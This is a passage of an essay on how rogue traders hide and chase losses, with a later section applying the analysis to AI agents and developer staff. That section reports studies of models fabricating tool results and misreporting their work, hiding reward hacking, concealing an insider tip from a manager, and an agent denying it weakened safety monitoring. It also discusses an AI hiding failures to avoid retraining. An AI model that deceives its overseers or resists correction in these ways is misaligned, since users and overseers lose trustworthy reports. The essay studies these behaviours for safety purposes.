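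Before Klein entered his first false trade, two outside reviews, finished in December 2019 and January 2020, had criticised Macquarie's checks for unauthorised trading. The FCA concluded that the bank would probably have caught Klein much earlier if it had carried out its own plan to fix them. Staff noticed unmatched trades in July 2020, about a month after he began, but did not follow the matter through. In a statement quoted in Sharecast's *Macquarie fined £13m after junior trader posts 400 fake trades* (2024), the regulator said that timely action could have substantially reduced or avoided the cost.

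### How soon a bank has to look

A simple formula shows how the speed of growth and the speed of discovery combine. Suppose a hidden loss starts at L and grows continuously at a rate g per month, so that after t months it is L × e^(gt). Suppose also that discovery comes at random, at a rate h per month. The average wait is then 1/h months, and the chance that the loss is still hidden after t months is e^(−ht). Adding up the size of the loss at every possible moment of discovery, weighted by its probability, gives

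average loss at discovery = L × h / (h − g).

This works only if h is greater than g. Otherwise the loss grows at least as fast as the chance that it stays hidden shrinks, so the average loss has no upper limit other than the money available to the trader.

If the loss doubles every 3.5 months, roughly as Leeson's did in 1993 and 1994, g is 0.693 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.198. The table's last column assumes that the money runs out after ten doublings, when the loss is 1,024 times its original size.

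| Average wait before discovery | Average multiple of the first loss, unlimited money | Average multiple, money for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 months | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 months | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 5 months | 102 | 7.7 |
| 6 months | no limit | 14 |
| 12 months | no limit | 95 |

Increasing the average wait from three months to four nearly doubles the average loss. The critical wait is 1.44 times the doubling time, or about five months here. At the rate Leeson's losses grew in his last three weeks, it would have been about eighteen days.

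Most of the losses behind these averages are small. With an average wait of four months, the bank finds half of them before they have grown by 75%. But about 1 in 335 grows more than a hundredfold, compared with 1 in 2,300 when the average wait is three months. A bank that judged its checks by the typical loss would barely notice the difference.

These numbers are illustrative and rest on crude assumptions. In practice, hidden losses grow in bursts, and discovery is not purely random. A larger loss usually needs more cash and more explanation, although Iguchi and Kerviel hid enormous sums without much trouble.

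More seriously, the formula covers only traders who keep losing. With fair bets, the trader who was £6 million down cost his bank £6 million on average however long he went on, because he usually won the money back, which offset the rarer, larger losses. On average across everyone who hides a loss, early discovery therefore saves the cost of the trading and the extra damage done by a ruinous loss. That saving may be far less than the table suggests.

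Regular checks limit the growth of hidden losses better than random ones. If a bank examines every trader's positions once every six months and never misses anything, a new hidden loss goes undiscovered for three months on average. With the same doubling time of 3.5 months, it grows 1.9-fold on average and never more than 3.3-fold. If discovery is random, with the same average wait, the loss grows 2.5-fold on average and has no upper limit.

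Krawiec, in *The Return of the Rogue*, proposes making two weeks' leave compulsory for bank employees, which American regulators had only strongly encouraged. Leave is a regular check because a colleague looks after the trader's positions while he is away. Kerviel took four days off in 2007, according to WilmerHale. But if the only check is leave once a year, a loss that doubles every 3.5 months can grow nearly elevenfold before anyone sees it.

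### When the trader knows a review is coming

A trader who knows when a check is coming may tidy his records for the day, as Leeson did at the end of most months. He may also try to win the money back before then, so announcing a review could be dangerous.

Suppose the trader who is £6 million down has been making fair bets of £1 million, ten a day. On average, he will make 564 bets, over about eleven weeks, before he either recovers the money or loses the full £100 million. Now the bank announces a review in two weeks. In the 100 bets he has left, his chance of getting back to zero is about 55 per cent. If he instead stakes the whole hidden loss each time, his chance of getting back to zero within four bets is about 94 per cent.

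The announcement gives him a strong reason to switch to large bets. If he fails, the review finds a loss of about £13 million on average if he kept to small bets, and £96 million if he switched. Fear of a surprise check also gives him a reason to hurry, but a surprise check finds whatever loss he has that day.

Rusnak's behaviour does not fit this prediction very well. In late November or early December 2001 the treasurer told him to bring the currency positions on Allfirst's balance sheet below $150 million. He had done so by the end of the year, but in mid-January they jumped in a single day to well over $200 million. He seems to have reduced them only for the year-end. On 28 January the treasurer announced that the bank was closing Rusnak's positions, and three days later a manager questioned him about the unconfirmed options. He forged twelve confirmations on his personal computer, in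 a file called "fake docs", and the following Monday he did not come to work.

According to Promontory Financial Group, the hidden loss grew by only $17.2 million between New Year and 8 February. But Rusnak may have had little room for a last large bet, because there were orders to close his positions.

The evidence from the other cases is mixed. Kerviel traded €11.2 billion of futures in two days while accountants were questioning him, and Leeson kept buying while Barings' staff were asking about missing money. Iguchi's losses grew slowly after American examiners criticised his branch. Markets were falling when Kerviel and Leeson made their purchases, so it is hard to separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the losses. A bank can avoid the problem by stopping the trader from trading as soon as it announces the review. Compulsory leave does this automatically, provided that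 he cannot trade while away, but Allfirst let Rusnak trade on his holidays.

### What confessing may cost

The trader who is £6 million down has a 94 per cent chance of recovering his losses. If he expects punishment only when his bets fail, his expected punishment for staying silent is 6 per cent of the full penalty. Confessing is better for him only if the penalty for it is smaller than that.

This condition is hard to meet. If he regards getting caught as being as bad as losing ten years' pay, confessing must seem less bad to him than losing about seven months' pay. Dismissal alone could easily cost him more than that, particularly if other banks would not hire him afterwards. He may also want to avoid closer supervision, like the lenders who avoided downgrading a borrower because monitoring would follow.

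A trader has more reason to confess when the bank is more likely to find the loss. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the bank finds it before he has won or lost everything, and that the penalty is then the same. His expected penalty for staying silent is now 20 per cent plus 6 per cent of the remaining 80 per cent, or about 25 per cent of the full penalty. Confessing can cost him up to two and a half years' pay and still be the better choice. A bank that rarely finds hidden losses therefore has to be much more forgiving to get a confession than one that looks often.

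Penalties also affect how far a trader goes once he has started. In 1970 the economist George Stigler argued that punishments should rise with the harm done, because someone who already faces the maximum for a small offence has no reason to avoid a larger one. Marginal deterrence, the effect of the extra penalty for a larger offence, is weak for a trader who would lose his career and perhaps his freedom over a hidden loss of £6 million, and little more over one of £600 million.

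Klein's case shows how weak it can be. The FCA bases fines of this kind on up to 40 per cent of a person's pay during the breach, and the percentage depends partly on the size of the loss. Klein had earned £288,203, so the calculation started at 40 per cent of that, or £115,281. Each further month of hiding would have added about £6,000, however fast the loss was growing.

The regulator then took off 10 per cent because Klein had cooperated and 30 per cent because he settled early, which reduced the fine to £72,600. He earned both reductions after the bank had confronted him, when he had no loss left to hide. He paid nothing, because any fine would have caused him serious financial hardship, but the regulator banned him from the industry.

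An offer of leniency can have the same weakness as a flat penalty. Suppose a bank promises that anyone who confesses will bear only 5 per cent of the full penalty, whatever the loss. The trader who is £6 million down could accept, or he could first stake £6 million on a fair coin toss. If he wins, he owes nothing, and if he loses, he can still confess for 5 per cent. Betting cuts his average penalty to 2.5 per cent, so he bets. The same reasoning applies at £12 million and £24 million. He confesses only at £48 million, when one more loss would ruin him, and one trader in eight would lose that much.

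The table compares that offer with a price that rises with the loss. All prices are percentages of the full penalty.

| Hidden loss | Chance of ruin if he keeps betting | Flat price of confessing | Rising price of confessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6m | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| £12m | 12% | 5% | 11% |
| £24m | 24% | 5% | 23% |
| £48m | 48% | 5% | 47% |

With the rising penalty, a trader who has lost £6 million does better to confess than to bet on a coin toss. Confessing at once carries a penalty of 5 per cent, while the toss gives him an even chance of having to confess with a penalty of 11 per cent, which averages 5.5 per cent. For confessing to be the better choice at every stage, the penalty has to more than double whenever the loss doubles, while staying below the chance of ruin.

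These margins are thin, and a trader who trusts his judgement will ignore them. If he believes he has a 60 per cent chance of winning the next bet, as Leeson and Kerviel might have after their earlier recoveries, betting seems to cost him 4.4 per cent, and he keeps betting. The bank would have to offer such a trader a much lower price at the start, or raise it more steeply.

### Whether leniency invites the first breach

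One objection is that a trader who knows he can confess for a smaller penalty has less reason to obey his limits. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell answered a general form of this objection in 1994. Suppose an offender has a one in ten chance of paying a £1,000 fine, so that the offence costs him £100 on average. If the authorities offer him a fine of slightly less than £100 for confessing, he will confess, and the offence will cost him almost as much as before. The authorities keep nearly all of the deterrence and no longer need to investigate him.

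For the trader, that means setting the penalty for confessing just under 6 per cent of the full penalty. If he breaks his limit and loses, his expected penalty is about 6 per cent of the full one whether he confesses or gambles. The employer gains more from his confession than from most, because it also stops the harm from growing. Kaplow and Shavell's basic argument does not depend on this benefit, but the benefit strengthens the case for leniency when the offence is a hidden loss.

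The objection applies again if the bank makes confessing cost too little. Suppose a trader considers an unauthorised bet at even odds, expecting to earn a bonus if he wins and to confess if he loses. The bet is worth making whenever the bonus is larger than the cost of confessing. When confessing costs nearly seven months' pay, only a large bonus would tempt him. If the bank cuts that to one month's pay, a modest bonus is enough. A trader with a conscience, who would have confessed even at the higher cost, also has less to lose by betting.

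Kaplow and Shavell assume that people weigh the penalties before they offend. Klein told the regulator he thought his first deception would last only a day, and Leeson expected his to last no more than two. Someone who does not foresee a long concealment is not thinking about the penalty for it when he starts, so reducing that penalty for those who confess should do little to encourage him. This favours leniency, but it relies on what two men said after they were caught.

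Most evidence on real leniency schemes comes from other fields. In the United States, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can escape prosecution, and the government made this offer more generous and predictable in 1993. In a 2009 paper, the economist Nathan Miller studied two decades of American cartel cases and found that the number of cartels discovered rose when the new policy began, then fell below its earlier level. That pattern is consistent with leniency first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones, though cartels may also have become better at hiding.

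Fear that a partner will confess first gives cartel members a reason to come forward that most rogue traders lack. Hughes and Adoboli each knew about the undeclared pool of profits, so either could have confessed first, yet Hughes kept quiet. An offer to protect only the first of them to come forward might have changed his mind.

American aviation offers leniency to people who acted alone. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident can usually avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it within ten days to a system run by NASA. The protection does not cover deliberate violations or crimes. A bank could draw a similar line by forgiving a loss that a trader reports within days, even one over the limit, while punishing false records. This would protect an honest trader with a bad position and give a dishonest one a deadline for reporting his loss. It would not help someone already months into a deception,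 so the bank would need a separate offer for him.

Firms that discover a hidden loss must also choose whether to report it. Macquarie told the FCA immediately and cooperated fully. The FCA reduced its fine for this but increased it because the firm had ignored earlier public warnings, so the net reduction was only 5 per cent. The regulator then doubled the fine to deter others and took off 30 per cent for an early settlement, leaving £13 million. Daiwa, which kept quiet for eight weeks, paid $340 million and lost its American business. The two cases differ in size, country and period, so comparing them cannot show how much of Daiwa's heavier penalty was due to its silence.

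### The gambles that nobody sees

Abdel-khalik (2014), in *Prospect Theory predictions in the field*, collected 60 cases of traders and other risk-takers who together lost more than $140 billion, an average of $2.33 billion each. All were young men, and almost all had doubled their bets as they lost. He offers the cases as real-life support for prospect theory, which researchers had tested mainly in laboratories. But he warns that the cases are not systematic enough for standard statistical methods.

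The main difficulty is how a case gets onto such a list. Imagine 640 traders who each hide a £1 million loss. Of these, 64 stake the whole hidden loss on each bet until they recover it, and the other 576 bet £100,000 at a time. On average, one of the 64 loses six bets in a row and ends up down £64 million, while the other 63 get back to zero. The small bettors would need hundreds more losses than wins to do as badly. Anyone who collected losses above £50 million would find only the one trader, who doubled after each loss, and might conclude that traders with hidden losses nearly always double, even though only one in ten of this group did.

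The doubling times of Iguchi's, Leeson's and Rusnak's losses have the same bias, because a slow-growing loss is less likely to become famous. Their cases show how quickly a disaster can develop, but they probably exaggerate how quickly an ordinary hidden loss grows. Early confessions are also missing from the public record. A trader who confesses to a £20,000 loss on the second morning may get a reprimand that nobody outside the bank hears about, so we can't tell from the record how often traders confess early or how banks treat those who do.

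Even in known cases, it can be hard to establish when the losses began. When Allied Irish Banks announced Rusnak's fraud in February 2002, its chief executive said the losses had started in 2001. Within weeks the bank had traced them to 1997. If investigators had accepted the first date, Rusnak's losses would have seemed to grow from nothing to hundreds of millions of dollars in about a year.

More hidden positions come to light when markets are turbulent. Krawiec describes how the upheaval after the American mortgage crisis exposed unauthorised trading at several institutions in 2008, including trading that lost $141.5 million at the broker MF Global and €600 million at the French bank Caisse d'Epargne. In a calmer year, some of those traders might have closed their positions at a profit without their trading becoming public.

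Banks could look for the missing cases in their own records. Klein accounted for 70 per cent of the cancelled, amended and backdated trades on his desk between June 2020 and December 2021, because he had to keep changing the dates on his false entries. A trader who recovered his losses may have left a similar trail. If banks searched several years of records for such patterns, including the records of traders who finished with a profit, they could begin to estimate how many hidden losses end in recovery and how long they last.

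## AI agents and staff at AI developers

A language model is a computer program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce new text. Developers turn language models into agents by giving them a task and tools, such as a web browser or access to a company's database. An agent can fail when nobody is watching, and the user may see only its report. People wrote much of the text that models learn from, and people chase losses and defend bad decisions, so models may have learned to do both.

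A rogue trader both hides a loss and bets to recover it. Researchers have mostly tested AI models on one of these behaviors at a time.

### Staw's task, played by a language model

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Emilio Barkett, Olivia Long and Paul Kröger gave Barry Staw's investment task to o4-mini, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. In the basic version, the model divided the $20 million as Staw's students had. The table shows the average amount, over 2,000 runs, that the model gave to the division that had received the first investment.

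| Who made the first decision | How that division then performed | Average given to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Badly | $4.65m |
| The model | Well | $14.41m |
| A predecessor | Badly | $5.18m |
| A predecessor | Well | $14.19m |

Staw's students gave a failing division the most money when they had chosen it themselves, whereas the model gave the least in that case. But when the model had made the first decision, and only then, the prompt warned it that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgement. That warning could explain the small gap between $4.65 million and $5.18 million. The training text probably also included accounts of Staw's famous experiment, so the model may have reproduced the textbook answer.

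In a second version, the model advised an executive, and the results are hard to interpret. It never supported putting more money into a failing division, but it supported moving money out of one only 12.6 per cent of the time. It supported moving money out of a successful division 85.8 per cent of the time, the opposite of how it invested when it decided alone.

Barkett and his colleagues then had two copies of the model discuss a failing division for three rounds before deciding. They counted escalation in 46.2 per cent of runs when one copy decided and the other only advised, and in 99.2 per cent when the two were equals. But the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It gives the same two percentages as the average share of money that went to consumer products, and they cannot average out to the 48.7 per cent it reports for all runs. Someone should repeat this experiment before a company relies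 on the result.

In the last version, the model played a finance executive who had championed one division for more than twenty years. The executive held stock options tied to that division, was getting divorced and had a child's college fees to pay. The model put 68.95 per cent of a $50 million budget into the failing division. The researchers compared this with an assumed neutral share of 50 per cent, because they had no control group without the personal details. The stock options could also explain the increase without pride or sunk costs, since the executive would gain if the division recovered.

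All of this evidence comes from one older model in role-play. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three other older models on a set of judgement errors that includes the sunk cost effect. On average, the errors moved the models' answers by 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale, but these averages combine the sunk cost effect with other errors.

### A slot machine that loses money on average

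The evidence for loss chasing is stronger. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a simulated slot machine. Each game began with $100, and the model could stop at any time. The machine paid three times the stake 30 per cent of the time, so a dollar bet returned 90 cents on average and the best choice was not to play.

In half of the games, every bet was $10. In the other half, the model could bet any whole number of dollars from $5 to $100. Bankruptcy rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 3.1 per cent of games with fixed bets, and from 5 to 72 per cent when the models chose their own bets.

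After a single loss, models that could choose how much to bet raised the share of their balance at stake by 58 per cent on average. A model that had just lost $10 of its $100 would bet about $14 of the remaining $90. This is less than double the previous bet, but more than the model needed to recover its loss, because a winning $5 bet would have brought in $10. The models also raised the share by 28 per cent after a win, so they were not reacting only to losses. Both averages are somewhat too high because the researchers counted every reduction in the share as no change.

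Lee and colleagues then gave one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, a little more freedom at a time.

| What the model could choose, besides when to stop | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because every bet was $70 | 2% |
| One bet size of up to $70, kept for the whole game | 5% |
| A new bet of up to $70 in every round | 85% |
| A new bet of up to $100 in every round | 80% |

They conclude that bankruptcy depends mostly on whether the model can choose a new stake after a loss. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect. A $70 loss leaves only $30, too little for another $70 bet, so some games may have ended early. But three other models also went bankrupt more often when they could choose, even with a limit of $10 a bet.

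In a second game, asking the models to set their own targets raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to 36 per cent. The models raised their targets during play in nearly half of those games. Telling the models to maximise the expected value of each bet narrowed the gap between free and fixed betting, but telling them to maximise the final balance did not.

Gambling for resurrection cannot explain these results, because nobody else bore the models' losses. The betting looks like loss chasing, though Lee and colleagues do not claim that the models feel anything like craving. The six models they tested are small or old by late-2026 standards, so newer models may bet quite differently.

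### Reports of work that agents did not do

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied what an agent reports when a tool fails. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, for facts such as a bank account balance, which it had to look up with a tool they had rigged to return nothing usable. They called an answer dishonest if it stated a value the tool had not supplied, or declined to answer and gave a false reason. By this measure, 14.1 per cent of answers were dishonest.

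The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, but reached 45.3 per cent when the tool reported success and returned a blanked-out value. So the model did not hide reported errors, and "dishonest" may be too strong a word for many of these answers. A model that presents a garbled balance as real may have missed the problem.

Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions, requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the lookup had worked. Dishonest answers fell from 97 out of 688 to 6. The researchers also checked nine software packages that companies use to build agents, and none included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

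*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents were more honest after repeated failures, the opposite of what we would expect if they behaved like traders. Agents that retried a failing tool at least three times made up a result in 7 per cent of cases and admitted failure in 82.2 per cent. Those that retried once or not at all made up a result in 20.7 per cent. But the agents chose how often to retry, so retrying may simply be a sign that an agent had noticed the failure.

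Other examples look more like cover-ups. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) describes a Qwen model that lacked the access code for an online service it needed. The model invented the service's entire reply, including an ID number and usage statistics, and wrote its report as if the reply were real. This resembles Iguchi's forged bank statements, though the forgery covered one task rather than eleven years. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents made up data when they could not read scanned bills. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied weakening the company's safety monitoring.

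Users also notice false reports from agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected accounts of agents going wrong, and in 679 of them, or 10.3 per cent, the agent had misreported what it did. One agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user found that it had left one unchanged. The percentage cannot show how often agents misreport their work in general, because people mostly write about agents that fail.

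None of these studies shows an agent taking larger risks to repair a failure it has already hidden. But a hidden failure can grow even if the agent takes no further risks. If an agent falsely reports that a piece of software works, other agents and people may build on it, and fixing it later then takes more work. Similarly, the interest Iguchi had to pay on missing bonds increased his shortfall each year.

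### Punishing and rewarding admissions

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model can learn to raise its score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking.

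*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. In a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, open mentions stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The original run was small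 and did not feed into any Google product, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

The lenders who avoided downgrading struggling borrowers faced a similar incentive, but they foresaw the consequence of a downgrade. Training can make a model's open admissions rarer simply because they scored badly, even if the model did not predict the low scores.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to produce a second output after its answer, called a confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. If the model cheated on the task, it keeps the reward it got by cheating and earns another for admitting it.

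They expect this to work because admitting a shortcut is easier than inventing a convincing lie about it. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the scoring program, so it can expect a higher reward from cheating. If it then lies in its confession, that might also succeed half the time. But if it confesses honestly and can point to the exact line of code that cheats, the scorer might accept the confession 90 per cent of the time, which makes honesty the better choice at that stage.

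One of their experiments supports this. The model had to write letters with a set number of words in each sentence, and the scorer was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words. During training, the scorer became worse at catching such failures. The same scorer judged the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent.

Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. Models were less likely to confess properly when they had misunderstood the task than when they had cheated on purpose. Confessions also seemed to get worse after training on a test of deliberate underperformance, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers without admitting why. A model may also answer every question on the confession form honestly but omit a problem that no question covers.

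A bank could not copy OpenAI's confession scheme, because a trader who could keep his bonus after admitting to an unauthorised bet would have a reason to make another. OpenAI can accept that risk during training because its researchers can use the confessions to find what to fix. But fixing the problem means changing the model, so a confession that earns an immediate reward also has a later consequence. This would matter only if models come to act on consequences beyond their next score, which the confession experiments did not test.

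Honesty about small matters may spread to larger ones. *Spilling the Beans* trained models to admit factual mistakes in their answers to simple questions. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), which summarises that work, the models then also admitted to hidden objectives when researchers questioned them. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest behaviour in an add-on that stays switched off while the model works, so that training for honesty cannot affect the work.

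### Whether an AI has anything to gamble for

Suppose an AI system has failed at something important, and its developer will certainly retrain or replace it if it admits the failure. If it hides the failure, that will happen only if someone finds out. The worst outcome for the system is the same either way, so its loss is capped, like that of the owner of an insolvent savings bank, and its users bear any further harm. The system would not need any special liking for risk to hide the failure, because even a small chance of escaping replacement is better than none.

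However, an AI agent would need to prefer staying as it is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any lasting goal would give an advanced AI this preference, since a system that has been switched off or given new goals cannot pursue its old ones. His argument does not establish that today's models have lasting goals.

An AI's attitude to risk affects how much a developer would have to offer it to confess. Suppose an AI that hides a failure has a 25 per cent chance of getting 100 units of something it values, and otherwise gets nothing.

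| How the AI values x units | Smallest guaranteed payment it would prefer to hiding |
|---|---|
| √x (dislikes risk) | just over 6.25 units |
| x (indifferent to risk) | just over 25 units |
| x² (likes risk) | just over 50 units |

An AI that dislikes risk would therefore be much cheaper to win over. In a 2025 essay, the AI safety researchers Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris proposed roughly this kind of deal with AI systems whose aims differ from their developers'. An AI would have difficulty trusting such a deal, because it could not enforce it in court. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 that AI systems should have rights to own property and make contracts, partly so that they would gain more from cooperating with people than from fighting them.

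Experiments on concealment give some reason to doubt that current models have the motive. Several use a role-play in which the model manages a share portfolio, receives an illegal tip about a merger and has to report to its manager. In *When Agents Collude* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B traded on the tip and told its manager that it had relied on public information. In its private reasoning, it wrote that the report should leave the tip out. This looks like the behaviour of a trader protecting his gains.

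Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that such behaviour does not show where the aim came from, because the experimenter supplies the role, the pressure and often the goal. He measured how strongly two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, favoured a false "no" when the manager asked about the tip. Gemma favoured it 33 percentage points more when the manager did not already know the truth, and Qwen 13 points more. The chance to mislead someone therefore affected the answers, though the size of the effect depended heavily on how he worded the question.

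Shkolnikov then told the models that their objective was to maximise returns. If they were concealing the tip to serve that objective, the instruction should have increased concealment when concealing the tip protected the gains and reduced it when concealing the tip lost them. Concealment rose in both cases, by 12 and 3 points for Gemma and by 9 and 4 for Qwen. The models may have been playing the role of a greedy trader rather than working out which choice would pay. He treats this result as exploratory because checks showed that the models had not reliably registered which choice that was.

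In his view, nobody has yet shown that a model deceives people to serve an objective of its own. But a model can also do harm while pursuing an objective that someone gave it. A company that tells an agent to hit a profit target creates both the role and the pressure, much as Adoboli said UBS did for him.

Memory also matters, because an agent that starts each task with no record of earlier ones has no accumulated loss to win back, much like the stock traders in Garvey's study. An agent that works for weeks and keeps its own notes could carry a loss forward. Researchers could also use such agents to study whether concealment itself leads to larger bets, which has not yet been tested, by letting only some of them leave a loss out of their reports.

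### Breaches and failed tests at an AI developer

People at an AI developer may also have failures to hide. None of the studies above covers them, so the comparison with traders rests only on the trading cases.

An engineer might leave a server unprotected and later find that an intruder has copied the files that make up a model. Like a rogue trader, she risks at most her job and perhaps a lawsuit, while the harm to other people could be far larger. But unlike the trader, she has no bet that could undo the loss. She might delete the access records or try to trace the intruder alone, but neither would reverse the theft, and either could make things worse. Loss chasing and gambling for resurrection both require a chance to win back what was lost, so they predict little here beyond her staying silent.

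Staff at AI developers may resemble Daiwa's executives more than Iguchi. The executives hid Iguchi's loss but did not bet to recover it. A developer's managers could also want to choose when bad news comes out, for example if a breach was discovered shortly before a product launch.

A failed safety test is more like a losing trade because the person responsible can try again. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault that a test misses 20 per cent of the time. An engineer could repeat the test until the model passes and report only that run, which would hide the fault without fixing it. If the runs are independent, he has a 67 per cent chance of a pass within five attempts and an 89 per cent chance within ten.

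An employee who reruns a failed test on a model raises the stakes later, as more people use the model, whereas a doubling trader raises them with each attempt. The employee may sincerely believe the first failure was a fluke, just as Leeson and Kerviel had grounds to think a losing market would recover. If he had argued for releasing the model, escalation of commitment could make him slower to accept the bad result. A colleague who had no part in that decision would have less to defend and could run the test again.

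An engineer hiding a false test result gets no margin calls and needs even less cash than Iguchi did to hide his missing bonds. The false result could therefore stay hidden until users run into the fault or an outsider repeats the test. The delay would do the most damage where the harm keeps growing, for instance while an intruder still has access or the model is spreading to new products.

A developer could reduce this risk by having someone other than the person who needs a pass control the log of every test run. Daiwa never enforced that kind of separation on Iguchi. Staff who check the logs would also catch false results from agents. An employee who finds that an agent invented part of a safety test is in the position Leeson described. The mistake is someone else's, and at first the employee has little to lose by reporting it.

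Google's account of the misplaced penalty shows that a developer will sometimes publish its own mistakes. That mistake was probably easy to admit, since the training run was small and no product depended on it. A failed test in the week before a major release would be much harder to admit, both for the company and for the employee who found it.
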